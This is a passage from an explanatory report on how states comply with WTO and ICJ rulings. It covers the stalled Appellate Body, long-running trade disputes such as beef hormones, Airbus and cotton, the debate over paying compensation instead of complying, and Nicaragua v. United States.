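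Michael Bechtel and Thomas Sattler found a more positive effect, according to Hofmann and Kim. The winner's exports were higher in the first two years after a ruling, but the gain disappeared in the next two. Countries that joined the case only as third parties gained about as much. The two results may be compatible, because Bechtel and Sattler started counting at the ruling, while Hofmann and Kim started at compliance, which can come years later.

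Trade can also recover without compliance. Under a 2009 deal the EU kept its ban on hormone-treated beef, contrary to the ruling, but opened a duty-free quota for other beef. The quota for the United States rose to 45,000 tonnes in August 2012.

### Appeals into the void

All the compliance rates above come from a period when a losing member could delay a ruling but not block it. That changed in December 2019, when the American refusal to fill vacancies left the Appellate Body with too few members to hear appeals. Japan's trade ministry, METI, lists the American complaints: the body missed its 90-day deadline, let members finish cases after their terms ended, gave opinions on questions it did not need to answer, reviewed what domestic laws meant and treated its own reports as precedents.

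On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the vacant seats on the Appellate Body, and the United States again refused, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The American delegate said the breaches had become systemic and recalled 56 examples from 2000 to 2019.

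Trade lawyers call an appeal to the empty Appellate Body an "appeal into the void". The panel report then stays unadopted, so the reasonable period for compliance never begins and the winner cannot get permission to retaliate. Such an appeal breaks no rule, because members still have the right to appeal.

Estimates differ on how often members have appealed "into the void", to an Appellate Body that no longer hears cases. The WTO's annual report for 2023 lists 25 disputes with pending appeals at the end of 2022. The encyclopedia article *Appellate Body* puts the number of blocked rulings at 32 by April 2025. In September 2026 the director of the WTO's legal affairs division also counted 25 appeals into the void, four of them in the past year, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). The lower figure probably leaves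 out disputes that the parties have since settled, or appeals that were already waiting when the body stopped. The broader count is probably about 36 now.

Of the 32 blocked rulings, eleven came from complaints against the United States, which itself appealed most of them, and two came from complaints it had brought. India and Indonesia have also blocked rulings by appealing, Indonesia in 2022 after it lost to the EU over its export ban on nickel ore. In February 2026 the United States appealed a ruling on tax credits under its Inflation Reduction Act. The day before, or perhaps the same day, it had blocked for the 95th time the proposal to revive the Appellate Body. Kanth (2026), in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*, calls the appeal contradictory.

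The WTO's legal director said that many members had accepted panel rulings so that implementation could start, and that the past year had also brought three resolutions and three settlements. But IISD's *Ending the WTO Dispute Settlement Crisis* concludes that losing members have generally appealed into the void. Any compliance rate for rulings since 2019 covers only the losing members that let the ruling become binding. These are presumably the ones most willing to comply, so a high rate would be weaker evidence of general compliance than it was before.

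The threat of an appeal also strengthens the loser's position in negotiations. A panel issued its report on Türkiye's restrictions on Chinese electric vehicles on 28 July 2026. The two governments have repeatedly asked the Dispute Settlement Body to postpone adopting the report, most recently until 17 December, while they look for a settlement. Both know that Türkiye could block the report by appealing.

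### The interim appeal arrangement

In April 2020 the EU, China and other members set up a substitute for the Appellate Body, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). Its participants promise not to block rulings by appealing to the Appellate Body while it cannot hear cases. If one of them wants to appeal, three arbitrators from a standing pool hear the appeal under Article 25 of the Dispute Settlement Understanding, which already allowed members to agree on arbitration. Their award is final without a vote by the Dispute Settlement Body, and the usual rules on the reasonable period for compliance, compliance panels and retaliation then apply.

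The arrangement has grown. It covered 58 WTO members and 59.5% of world trade in October 2025, according to Alchempro's *EU welcomes Vietnam to WTO's alternative arbitration arrangement* (2025). By March 2026 it had 34 participants, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026). Adding the EU's 27 member states brings the total to 61 of the 166 WTO members. The United States, India, Indonesia and Türkiye, which have blocked many of the rulings, have not joined and remain free to block more.

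In 2022, Colombia and the EU became the first to use the arrangement, in a dispute over duties on frozen fries. Members outside it can make the same promise for a single case, as Türkiye did with the EU that year in a dispute over medicines. In both cases the parties agreed in advance that the arbitrators' decision would be final, according to the WTO's annual report.

Since 2021, EU law has also allowed the EU to restrict trade, without WTO authorisation, with a country that has made no such promise if that country loses to it before a panel and then appeals to the Appellate Body, which can no longer hear cases.

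At the November 2026 meeting of the WTO's Dispute Settlement Body, Brazil asked for a panel on American duties of 25% and 12.5% on its goods. The United States objected, which delays the panel only until Brazil asks again. The United States has not joined the interim appeal arrangement that Brazil belongs to, so if Brazil wins, the United States can block adoption of the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

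## Why have the United States and the European Union left some WTO rulings unimplemented for years?

The United States and the European Union have mostly left WTO rulings unimplemented when compliance would have hurt an organised group or angered voters at home, and when delay had few consequences for the government. In the United States, presidents have carried out rulings more often and faster than Congress has. The table lists the best-known disputes, along with a meat labelling case in which the prospect of retaliation ended the delay.

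| Dispute | Date of binding ruling | Retaliation the WTO allowed per year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on hormone-treated beef | February 1998 | $116.8 million (US), C$11.3 million (Canada) | Ban remains, tariffs ended after a deal |
| EU banana regime | September 1997 | $191.4 million (US), $201.6 million (Ecuador) | Settled in 2012 |
| US Section 211 (Havana Club) | February 2002 | None, the EU never asked | Congress amended the law in 2024 |
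| US Byrd Amendment | January 2003 | Up to 72% of the disputed payments, for eight members | Repealed in 2006, with payments on older imports continuing |
| EU subsidies to Airbus | June 2011 | $7.5 billion (US) | Tariffs suspended in 2021 |
| US subsidies to Boeing | March 2012 | $4.0 billion (EU) | Tariffs suspended in 2021 |
| US meat labels | July 2012 | C$1.05 billion (Canada), $228 million (Mexico) | Repealed in 2015 |

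### Beef and bananas

The EU has banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones since the 1980s. In 1998 the Appellate Body found that the EU had not based its import ban on a proper risk assessment, as the WTO's agreement on food safety requires. The judges did not say that the meat was safe, so the EU could hope to keep the ban by producing better scientific evidence. European consumers had just lived through the mad cow disease crisis, and few politicians wanted to tell them that the ban had to end.

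In July 1999 the United States put 100% duties on European goods such as Roquefort cheese, truffles and mustard. The next month French farmers led by José Bové, who produced milk for Roquefort, dismantled a half-built McDonald's in the town of Millau. They blamed Washington for the tariffs rather than the EU, whose ban on hormone-treated beef had prompted them. The EU adopted a new version of the ban in 2003, based on new studies, and claimed it had complied. The United States and Canada kept their tariffs, and in 2008 the Appellate Body did not decide whether the new ban was lawful. The tariffs ended only after a deal on beef quotas.

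The EU's banana regime favoured bananas from former European colonies in Africa, the Caribbean and the Pacific through tariffs, quotas and import licences. Some of these countries depended on banana exports, and France and Spain also wanted to protect growers on their own islands. The United States hardly exports bananas but complained, together with four Latin American countries, on behalf of companies such as Chiquita. The EU revised the rules in time for the January 1999 deadline, but a panel found that they still discriminated.

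The United States then put 100% duties on handbags, bed linen and other goods, and lifted them in 2001 in return for a promise of further reform. Latin American exporters had to sue again over the tariff that followed. In 2009 the EU agreed to cut it in stages from €176 to €114 a tonne. The governments declared the dispute over in 2012, 15.2 years after the ruling. *Dilemmas of Delegation* (Creamer 2016), a Harvard dissertation on WTO rulings, gives this as the longest time among the resolved disputes.

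### The Byrd Amendment

The Continued Dumping and Subsidy Offset Act of 2000, known as the Byrd Amendment after Senator Robert Byrd, gave the proceeds of anti-dumping and anti-subsidy duties to the American companies that had supported the complaints. The duties already helped these companies by making their foreign competitors' goods more expensive. Eleven WTO members challenged the law at the WTO and won.

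The EU and Canada began retaliating in May 2005, and Mexico and Japan followed. Congress repealed the act in February 2006 but let payments continue for goods imported before October 2007. Because customs officials often settle the final duties years after import, payments continued after that date. The Congressional Research Service's *WTO Dispute Settlement* (2011) reports that the EU and Japan were still retaliating in 2011.

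The U.S. government (2017) told the Dispute Settlement Body that it had taken "all actions necessary" on the Byrd Amendment and owed no more progress reports, even if the EU disagreed. In *U.S. Statements at the April 27, 2018, DSB Meeting*, it added that the EU also stops reporting when others dispute its compliance. The EU has the better argument, because the ruling was against the payments and some companies were still receiving them. But little money was still at stake. The EU recalculates its extra duty each year from the payments, and in some years the rate fell well below 1%. A proposal summarised by Regfollower would set a minimum below which the EU would not retaliate.

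### Havana Club

Section 211 of a 1998 American budget law stops US courts from enforcing certain rights to trademarks of businesses that Cuba confiscated without compensation, unless the original owner consents. It mainly affected Havana Club rum. Cuba seized the brand from the Arechabala family, whose claim Bacardi later bought. Bacardi sells a Havana Club made in Puerto Rico, while a venture between Cuba and the French company Pernod Ricard owns the name almost everywhere outside the United States.

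The panel rejected 13 of the EU's 14 claims, according to *Section 211 Omnibus Appropriations Act of 1998*, a page by the US trade representative's office. The Appellate Body reversed the one finding in the EU's favour but found that Section 211 might in some situations discriminate against foreign owners. Congress therefore had to remove only the discrimination, either by repealing the section, which would have helped the Cuban venture, or by rewriting it, which Bacardi could accept.

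The United States did neither for more than twenty years. It and the EU had already extended the first deadline three times by early 2004, according to the Congressional Research Service (2004). When the last extension ran out in June 2005, the EU agreed not to ask to retaliate for the time being. About 20 members criticised the United States at a meeting in July 2014, and the American delegate could report only that six bills had been introduced in Congress, according to IP-Watch's *At WTO, Nations Blast US for Continued Failure* (2014).

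Congress finally amended Section 211 through the *No Stolen Trademarks Honored in America Act of 2023*, which became law on 1 December 2024. The act removed the words that limited one of the two main prohibitions to Cuban nationals, so it probably cures at least part of the discrimination. It also extended the ban, which had applied to the courts, to cover the executive branch, including the trademark office. By April 2026 Section 211 was no longer among the disputes on which the United States reports, according to a list by Third World Network, a non-profit that follows WTO meetings.

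The new law may leave the Cuban venture worse off than the old one did. In January 2016 the American government let the Cuban state company pay its overdue renewal fees (Third World Network, 2016), and in June 2026 an appeals court upheld the renewal. Bacardi replied that the registration was due for renewal again on 27 June and that the new act would probably settle the matter (The Spirits Business, 2026). Cuba's foreign ministry has rejected the act, according to WiredJA's *Cuba denounces U.S. theft of Havana Club rum trademark*. A state can end discrimination by applying the same restriction to everyone, so the EU may have obtained compliance without getting French-Cuban rum into American shops.

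### Airbus and Boeing

In October 2004 the United States withdrew from an agreement with the EU on support for aircraft makers and challenged European aid to Airbus. The EU brought a parallel case about US support for Boeing. European governments had financed new Airbus models with loans on better terms than banks would offer. Boeing had benefited from research money from NASA and the Defense Department, and from state tax breaks. Each side lost the case against it, and Creamer notes that both called the Boeing ruling a victory.

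In the Airbus and Boeing disputes, neither the United States nor the EU wanted to stop subsidizing its manufacturer while the other was still in breach. Each made some changes and said it had complied, which forced the other to start new proceedings. The WTO authorized the United States to retaliate in October 2019, more than eight years after the Airbus ruling, and the United States imposed tariffs on European aircraft, wine, cheese and single malt whisky. The EU received its authorization a year later and imposed tariffs within a month. In December 2019, days before the Appellate Body lost its quorum, the EU appealed a panel's finding that it still had not complied, and that appeal has not been heard.

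Tariffs, or the prospect of them, brought concessions in the Airbus and Boeing disputes. Washington State, where Boeing builds many of its airliners, repealed a tax break in March 2020 with the company's support. In July Airbus agreed to pay more on its French and Spanish government loans. In June 2021 the EU and the United States agreed to suspend their tariffs until July 2026, but they did not agree that either side had complied.

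### Meat labels

A 2008 American law required shops to state where the animals behind their beef and pork were born, raised and slaughtered. Canada and Mexico won a WTO case against the law because the record-keeping gave American meat companies a reason to avoid foreign cattle and pigs. In 2013 the US Department of Agriculture tried to comply by making the labels more detailed, but the United States lost again.

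On 7 December 2015 WTO arbitrators capped retaliation by Canada and Mexico against the US country-of-origin labelling rule at about US$1 billion a year in total. Eleven days later Congress repealed the rule for beef and pork in a large spending law, so neither country had to raise tariffs.

Canada and Mexico were the two largest markets for American exports, so the threat was credible. The powerful meat packing industry had also long been asking Congress to repeal the labels, and the House of Representatives had already voted for repeal by 300 to 131 in June. Congress probably acted when it did because of the arbitrators' figure, but the industry's support for repeal helped.

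### Congress and the president

A WTO ruling has no direct effect in American law until Congress or the executive branch acts on it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Dispute Settlement in the World Trade Organization (WTO)* explains. Brewster and Chilton argue in *Supplying Compliance* (2014) that American compliance depends more on which branch must act than on foreign pressure. A president can lift an emergency tariff alone, and an agency can change its own regulations, but changing a statute takes majorities in both houses. Members of Congress lose little at home when they annoy a foreign government.

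In "Supplying Compliance", Rachel Brewster and Adam Chilton examined all 113 complaints brought against the United States up to the end of 2011. After they merged duplicates and removed cases that the United States had won, settled or was still fighting, 37 defeats remained. By January 2012 the government had fully complied in 24 of them (65%). When compliance required Congress to act, the probability of non-compliance was 42 to 63 percentage points higher, depending on the other factors in the model, and the chance that the United States would take a step to comply at any given moment was 77% to 94% lower.

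These estimates depend on very few cases. The article's lists imply that the United States had failed to comply with five of the seven rulings that required action by Congress and eight of the other 30. At least two classifications are open to question. Brewster and Chilton code the dispute over Japanese steel as a matter for the executive, although, as Creamer points out, the unfinished part requires a change to the Tariff Act. They also count the Byrd Amendment as non-compliance, although Congress had repealed it. The last column below again uses Fisher's exact test.

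| Coding | Failures when Congress had to act | Failures otherwise | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the article | 5 of 7 | 8 of 30 | 7% |
| The steel ruling also needs Congress | 6 of 8 | 7 of 29 | 1% |
| The Byrd repeal counts as compliance | 4 of 7 | 8 of 30 | 18% |
| Both changes | 5 of 8 | 7 of 29 | 8% |

Congress has the worse record in every row and has also been slow since 2012. In December 2025 the American delegation was still promising to confer with Congress about the steel ruling and one on music copyright, according to USTR's *U.S. Statements at the December 19, 2025, DSB Meeting* (2025). The study covers only one country, though, and its results may not carry over to others.

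Brewster and Chilton found that an industry's political donations did not predict compliance, which casts doubt on lobbying as a simpler explanation for these delays. Their measure is crude, however, because it adds up the donations of whole sectors of the economy, so a single determined company such as Bacardi would hardly affect it.

### When the loser wins part of the case

Creamer studied whether WTO judges can make compliance easier. Most rulings are mixed, so a trade minister who has to change a law can tell parliament that the judges upheld the rest of it. She calculated the share of findings in the losing government's favour in 125 disputes up to 2014 that required a change. A larger share was associated with faster compliance when legislation was needed, but made no difference when the executive could act alone.

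The effect is small, and a partial win does not speed up compliance in general. The 34 disputes in which the government lost on every claim took less than two years on average to resolve, about half as long as disputes with mixed results. Creamer suspects that in some of those 34 disputes the government had wanted to lose, so that it could blame the WTO for a reform it could not push through alone.

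Her main example is Canada. In 2000 a panel told it to stop letting makers of generic drugs build up stocks before a patent expired, but allowed them to keep developing and testing their versions. Ministers stressed the part they had won, and a bill to amend the Patent Act passed in a little over five months. But the same bill also carried out a second ruling, on the length of older patents, which Canada had lost completely, so the case doesn't establish that the partial win sped up compliance. Section 211 is an exception to the pattern, since the EU lost nearly all its claims and Congress still took 22 years to act.

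### What retaliation achieves

Brewster and Chilton found that the United States was no more likely to comply when the winner bought a lot of American exports, which suggests that fear of retaliation matters little. However, the size of a market does not show whether a government threatens to close it. The EU won cases against both Section 211 and an American tax break for exporters, but it asked to retaliate only over the tax break. In March 2004 it began charging extra duties, starting at 5% and rising by one point a month, with permission to retaliate by up to $4 billion a year. Congress repealed the tax break that October.

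Congress repealed the Byrd Amendment and the meat-labelling rules within months of retaliation or a firm threat of it. Retaliation by a large trading partner seems to work on Congress, although governments may retaliate only in disputes that matter to them, where they also push harder in other ways. Retaliation did much less against the EU's beef ban, which had broad public support, and it took years to move either side in the aircraft dispute.

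Most of the cost of retaliatory tariffs falls on people who had no part in the breach. Importers of the taxed goods and their customers pay some of it, and exporters in unrelated industries bear the rest. The Scotch whisky trade association estimates that whisky makers lost more than £500 million in sales to the United States because of tariffs imposed over subsidies to Airbus. Governments choose such targets in the hope that the exporters will lobby for compliance, but the exporters may direct their anger at the country that imposed the tariffs, as the farmers at Millau did.

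Small states rarely retaliate, because they would mainly hurt themselves. In 2007 arbitrators allowed Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country with about 100,000 people, to retaliate by $21 million a year against American restrictions on online gambling. Antigua had claimed $3.4 billion and the United States had put the loss at $3.3 million, according to Brewster and Chilton. Because tariffs would have had little effect, the arbitrators let Antigua suspend American copyrights and other intellectual property rights. Ecuador had won a similar right against the EU in a dispute over bananas. Neither country has used this right. To use it, a government needs new laws and companies willing to sell the copies, and it risks losing investment or aid.

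### Did defiance spread?

China and Brazil warned in 2015 that the American delay in complying with the Section 211 ruling was undermining the WTO's dispute system, according to IP-Watch's *Cuba, Large Friends Trying to Corner US into Compliance* (2015). The United States responded to such complaints by saying it had resolved more than 90% of its disputes, according to IP-Watch's *US Again Target of Complaints of Persistent Non-Compliance at WTO DSB* (2015).

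Creamer's data suggest that defiance had not spread by the end of 2014. At that point, 29 of the 125 disputes (23%) were unresolved, a share that had changed little since 2002 even though the number of disputes kept growing. A government that ignores one ruling may still carry out others. The EU, for example, ended its sugar export subsidies but kept its ban on hormone-treated beef.

Discussion of the oldest cases has become routine. In April 2026 the United States filed the 269th addendum to its first report on the steel ruling, according to USTR's *Statements by the United States at the Meeting of the WTO* (2026). In July the EU again said it wanted to resolve the music copyright case as soon as possible, and at the same meeting faced questions about its own long-running dispute over genetically modified crops, according to EEAS's *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July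 2026* (2026). Because both governments have overdue rulings, each has reason not to press the other too hard.

New cases of this kind still arise. The United States had until January 2023 to comply with a ruling on its duties on Spanish olives, but did not change the part of the Tariff Act behind the duties. The arbitrators awarded the EU $13.64 million a year, less than half of what it had asked for, according to Third World Network. The WTO authorised retaliation on 19 December 2025 (WTO, 2025). The United States had let the olives ruling become binding, which it did not do with the ruling on the Inflation Reduction Act's tax credits.

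## Can a state pay instead of complying?

A WTO member that loses a case can pay the winner to temporarily accept the breach, but it still has a duty to comply. The United States has paid cash in two disputes, over cotton subsidies and music copyright. The EU kept its ban on hormone-treated beef and instead let in more beef from untreated cattle.

The ICJ often orders a state to pay money, as it ordered Uganda to pay reparations to Congo, and the state complies by paying. A WTO ruling usually requires the losing member to change a law or policy. Article 3.7 of the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* allows compensation only if the member cannot practicably withdraw the offending measure at once, and only until it does. Under Article 22.1, compensation is voluntary and must be consistent with the WTO agreements, and neither compensation nor retaliation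 is "preferred to full implementation".

Compensation in the WTO normally means that the losing state lowers its tariffs on other goods. WTO members must generally treat each other equally, so the loser has to offer the lower tariffs to all of them, and the winner's competitors may take much of the benefit, a problem that cash payments avoid.

### The cotton payments

Brazil, a large cotton exporter, complained to the WTO about American cotton subsidies in 2002. According to the Congressional Research Service, a panel ruled in September 2004 that payments linked to the cotton price were holding down world prices and harming Brazil. These included marketing loans, which farmers could repay at a discount when prices fell. The United States had until 21 September 2005 to withdraw the payments or remove their effects. By 1 July 2005 it also had to withdraw two kinds of subsidy that WTO rules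 prohibit outright. "Step 2" payments compensated exporters for buying American cotton at more than the world price. Export credit guarantees covered loans to foreign buyers of American farm goods, for fees too low to cover the programme's costs.

Congress ended Step 2 in August 2006, after the government had spent almost $3.9 billion on it, but kept the price-linked payments. In 2008 the Appellate Body confirmed that the United States had still not complied. Brazil had asked to retaliate by $2.68 billion, according to IISD's *WTO gives Brazil the green light to retaliate against U.S. cotton subsidies*. In August 2009 arbitrators let Brazil retaliate by a fixed $147.3 million a year for the price-linked payments, plus an amount for the export guarantees that would change each year.

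Using 2008 data, Brazil put its total retaliation for the year from April 2010 at $829.3 million. It planned duties of up to 100% on 222 American goods worth $561 million, and wanted to take the remaining $268.3 million mostly from copyrights and patents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Brazil's WTO Case Against the U.S. Cotton Program*. Brazil argued that tariffs alone would raise costs for its own factories and consumers. The arbitrators let it retaliate outside trade in goods only when the yearly total passed a threshold.

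The variable amount depended heavily on where the guaranteed loans went. National Cotton Council's *Summary of Arbitration Decision in Brazil WTO Case*, by the American industry's trade body, gives a simplified version of the formula:

R = 1.034 × B + 0.099 × N

R is the retaliation allowed for the guarantees in the following year, B is the value of guarantees for Brazilian recipients and N is the value for everyone else. Guarantees worth $100 million therefore gave Brazil about $103 million in retaliation rights if they went to Brazilian recipients, but only about $10 million if they went elsewhere. In 2010 the US Department of Agriculture excluded Brazilian banks and exports to Brazil from the programme. This reduced the retaliation that Brazil, which had brought the case, could impose for the breach, even though total use of the programme had grown since 2008.

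In April 2010 the two governments agreed that the United States would pay $147.3 million a year, in monthly instalments of $12.275 million, into a fund for Brazil's cotton sector. The yearly sum equalled the arbitrators' figure for the price-linked payments. In return Brazil suspended its retaliation, and a framework agreement in June put off a final settlement until Congress wrote its next farm law. Members of the House of Representatives tried several times in 2011 to stop the payments and failed.

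The Department of Agriculture nevertheless cut the payment to $4.9 million in September 2013, citing automatic budget cuts, and stopped paying in October, saying it no longer had the authority. By then the United States had paid almost $496 million. Brazil could still retaliate, and in February 2014 its ministers recommended requesting another compliance panel while they tried to negotiate.

The 2014 farm law replaced most price-linked support for cotton with subsidised insurance. On 1 October 2014 the United States agreed to pay a final $300 million, which brought the total to about $796 million, and to limit its export guarantees to loans of up to 18 months. Brazil gave up its right to retaliate and promised not to challenge American cotton support until 30 September 2018, according to USTR's *Memorandum of Understanding Related to the Cotton Dispute (WT/DS267)* (2014). That promise covered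 marketing loans, one of the subsidies the panel had condemned.

The ruling had helped to push cotton out of the main price-support programmes, while other crops kept them, so IATP, an American advocacy group, was too harsh in calling the settlement Brazil's "unconditional surrender". But in February 2018 Congress made cotton eligible for price-linked payments again, under the name "seed cotton". Congress based the payments on past acreage, which probably distorts planting less than the old subsidies did.

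### What the payments left out

The arbitrators accepted an economic model in which the world cotton price would have been 9.4% higher in 2005 without the marketing loans and related payments. The low price hurt every country that exported cotton, but the $147.3 million was based only on Brazil's production.

Benin and Chad took part in the case as third parties, according to USTR's *Subsidies on Upland Cotton*, so they could argue before the panel but had no right to a remedy. In 2003 they had joined Burkina Faso and Mali in asking WTO members to end cotton subsidies and to compensate poor producers in the meantime. Their farmers received no payment from the ruling. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2010), the deal with Brazil acknowledged that the subsidies had also injured developing countries that never sued. The 2014 agreement allows Brazil's cotton institute to spend some of the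 money on cooperation with sub-Saharan Africa, but does not require it to.

The payments also did not match Brazil's losses over time. Brazil received nothing for the more than four years between the 2005 deadline and the first payment, because WTO remedies don't cover past harm. From 2010 to 2013 it may have received more than it was losing, since the fixed sum was based on 2005 data and US price support fell when crop prices rose. The money also went to an institute that could spend it on pest control, training and similar work, so farmers were not repaid for the low prices they had received for their cotton.

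### Music in bars, and beef

In 1998 Congress widened an exemption that let many American bars, restaurants and shops play music from radio and television without paying royalties. The EU won a WTO case against the exemption in 2000. In November 2001 arbitrators estimated the EU's loss at about €1.2 million a year. Both sides had agreed beforehand to accept the arbitrators' figure.

The EU then asked to retaliate but agreed to suspend the proceedings for talks. In June 2003 the United States paid a lump sum of $3.3 million into a fund for European music copyright holders, according to USTR's *Section 110(5) of US Copyright Act*. The payment equalled roughly three years of losses at the arbitrators' estimate, and both governments called the arrangement temporary. The exemption is still law more than twenty years later. American songwriters also lost royalties, but a WTO case cannot help them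 against their own government.

The beef dispute ended differently because the EU gave market access as compensation. Its 2009 duty-free quota covered only high-quality beef from cattle raised without hormones, so American ranchers who used hormones could benefit only by raising some of their cattle without them.

The EU opened the quota to any country whose beef qualified, and Australia, Uruguay and others gradually took most of it. In December 2016 the United States began the process of restoring the tariffs. In August 2019, with the consent of the other main suppliers, the two sides agreed to reserve 35,000 of the 45,000 tonnes for American beef, phased in over seven years. Much of the benefit of the first deal had therefore gone to other countries' exporters, and the United States got a better one partly because it could still threaten to retaliate.

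### Is payment a legitimate choice?

The law professors Schwartz and Sykes (2002), in *The Economic Structure of Renegotiation and Dispute Resolution in the WTO/GATT System*, defend paying instead of complying as a choice that WTO members deliberately left open. They treat trade agreements as contracts between politicians, who want political support as companies want profit. Nobody can write a contract that covers every situation, so keeping a promise will sometimes hurt one side more than it helps the other. If the first side breaks the promise and compensates the other for its loss, at least one side gains and neither is worse off. Economists call this an efficient breach.

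A contract could also require the other side's permission for any breach. Schwartz and Sykes think this would work badly at the WTO, which had 144 members when they wrote, because every affected member could hold out for a larger share of the gain from the breach. They think this is why a member may keep an unlawful measure as long as it accepts retaliation equal to the harm. Under the GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the WTO, the United States and others had increasingly retaliated on their own authority. In their view, the WTO's main innovation was to keep the penalty from getting too high.

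In *International Law Status of WTO Dispute Settlement Reports*, Jackson (2004) rejects this reading. He concedes that WTO rules have no clause as explicit as Article 94 of the UN Charter. But under those rules, compensation and retaliation are temporary, and unresolved rulings stay on the Dispute Settlement Body's agenda. The rules also provide that a member has "no obligation to withdraw" a measure that harms another member without breaking any rule. That exception would be pointless if members never had to withdraw measures that do break the rules.

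Schwartz and Sykes reply that "preferred" is a weak word, and that members who wanted compliance to be mandatory would have set a heavier penalty. Jackson attributes the light penalty to governments' reluctance to give an international body the power to punish them. His reading of the law is better. If a light penalty made compliance optional, states could also ignore ICJ judgments, because defying one brings no automatic sanction, but the Charter plainly obliges them to comply.

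He also objects to letting members buy their way out of rulings as a matter of policy. Rich states could do it far more easily than poor ones, and traders who rely on the rules would have no say in the price. Nor can anyone reliably measure the harm from breaking many modern trade rules, such as those on food safety. The cotton case supports this last point, since Brazil claimed about nine times the $294.7 million that the arbitrators' method gave for the periods they analysed.

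It also exposes a gap in the case for efficient breach. Suppose that complying would cost the losing government C, and that the breach costs the other governments H₁, H₂ and so on, all measured in the same units. The breach is efficient only if

C > H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₙ

But if the loser compensates only the member that sued, it gains from the breach whenever C > H₁. The United States compensated Brazil but not the West and Central African countries that also suffered losses, so its willingness to pay does not show that the subsidies were worth keeping, even politically. Schwartz and Sykes could answer that other injured members are free to sue and that the WTO's continued monitoring alerts them to the breach, but this does little for countries like Benin and Chad, which could threaten little retaliation if they won.

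The beef dispute supports Schwartz and Sykes best. In 2002 they cited the EU's ban as a measure that might be politically impossible to lift, and in 2009 the two sides reached a settlement close to what Schwartz and Sykes's theory would predict. The copyright case fits neither account well, because the United States left its law unchanged and stopped paying. The EU had not found it worthwhile to retaliate because so little money was at stake.

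The cotton payments fit Jackson's view that compensation should give a losing government time to comply. They held off retaliation until Congress passed a new farm law that changed the subsidies. But the final agreement expressly leaves open whether the United States had complied with the ruling.

### When payment can replace performance

Payment is an adequate substitute for compliance only if the harm can be measured, falls mainly on the state that receives the money, and can be reversed. None of the three disputes fully meets all of these conditions.

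| Dispute | Could the arbitrators measure the harm? | Did it fall mainly on the complainant? | Was it reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton | Roughly, with a price model | No, all cotton exporters lost | Partly, since farmers who gave up may not return |
| Music copyright | Fairly well, from royalties | No, other songwriters lost too | Yes, the bars could pay in future |
| Hormone-treated beef | Roughly, from lost exports | Mostly, the United States and Canada | Largely, exports could resume |

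Payment comes closest to replacing compliance when a tariff affects a single exporting country, because customs records show what the country used to sell and its companies can start selling again. Even then, the loser must keep paying, and the winner must be able to retaliate if it stops. Brazil could have retaliated against the United States in 2013, but a smaller country would have had to rely on American goodwill.

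Outside trade, whether payment can make up for a breach depends mostly on whether the harm can be reversed. Uganda could pay Congo for property its troops had destroyed, and the money could replace some of it, but no payment to Germany could have undone the execution of Walter LaGrand.

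## What do major powers do when a ruling touches their security?

Major powers usually refuse to obey a ruling that would restrain their armed forces or make them give up territory or sea they control. They carry out most other rulings, including some that affect their security less. All five permanent members of the Security Council have at some point rejected or ignored a decision against them, and the United States did so most openly after it lost to Nicaragua in 1986.

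### Nicaragua v. United States

After the left-wing Sandinistas took power in Nicaragua in 1979, the United States armed and paid rebels known as the Contras. In early 1984 the CIA had mines laid in Nicaraguan harbours, which damaged several foreign ships. On 6 April the United States notified the UN that its general acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction no longer covered disputes with Central American states. Nicaragua sued three days later, and the State Department said it had pre-empted the complaint, according to NZPA's *World Court may still decide complaint*. But in 1946 the United States had promised to give six months' notice before ending its acceptance, and the judges held it to that promise.

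On 10 May 1984 the Court ordered the United States to stop blocking or mining Nicaragua's harbours. All 15 judges, including the American one, voted for this measure. The United States complied, but probably not because of the order, since the mining had already stopped and the Senate had voted 84 to 12 a month earlier to condemn it. A second measure, requiring the United States to respect Nicaragua's sovereignty, passed by 14 votes to one, but the US government kept supporting the Contras.

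The best American argument against the Court's jurisdiction was that Nicaragua itself had never validly consented to it. Nicaragua had accepted the jurisdiction of the ICJ's predecessor in 1929 but never completed the ratification. In November 1984 the Court held that the old declaration was valid, although five judges disagreed. The United States announced on 18 January 1985 that it would take no further part in the case. That October President Reagan ended the country's general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction, which the State Department's top lawyer called an unsuccessful "experiment", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Rejects ‘Compulsory’ World Court Jurisdiction* (1985). The United States said it would still go to the Court when a treaty required it or both sides agreed.

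The Court ruled on 27 June 1986. The United States had never accepted jurisdiction over disputes under multilateral treaties unless every affected party was before the Court, so the judges mostly applied customary law instead of the UN Charter. They rejected the United States' defence that it was protecting Nicaragua's neighbours. The operative text of the ICJ's *Case Concerning the Military and Paramilitary Activities* records a finding, by 12 votes to three, that arming and financing the Contras was unlawful intervention. The judges also found that the United States had used force unlawfully and broken a 1956 friendship treaty. It had to stop at once and pay reparation, with the Court to set the amount later if the two states could not agree.

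Two days before the judgment, the House of Representatives had approved $100 million in aid for the Contras, most of it military. Reagan signed the aid into law that October.

### Two vetoes and the end of the claim

Nicaragua went to the Security Council, where the United States vetoed a draft resolution on 31 July 1986. Nicaragua then returned under Article 94 of the UN Charter, and a new draft called for full and immediate compliance with the ruling, according to Security Council Report's *S/18428*. The United States vetoed this draft as well, on 28 October. Both votes were 11 to one, with Britain, France and Thailand abstaining.

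The UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Seven Hundred and Eighteenth Meeting* (1986) contains governments' explanations of their October votes. The American ambassador, Vernon Walters, said that no court could assert jurisdiction where it had no basis for it. He also complained that states which did not accept the Court's compulsory jurisdiction were denouncing the United States for doing the same. This was a fair criticism of China and the Soviet Union, which voted for the draft. But the United States had accepted that jurisdiction before Nicaragua sued, and the judges had already ruled on its objections.

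Britain said that Nicaragua had largely brought its troubles on itself, but did not challenge the draft on legal grounds. France objected to what the draft said about the judgment. Thailand was uneasy because Article 94 seemed to make the Council decide whether a state had failed to perform a judgment, which is a legal question. China's delegate said that the countries concerned should respect the judgment, but thirty years later China took a position much like the American one.

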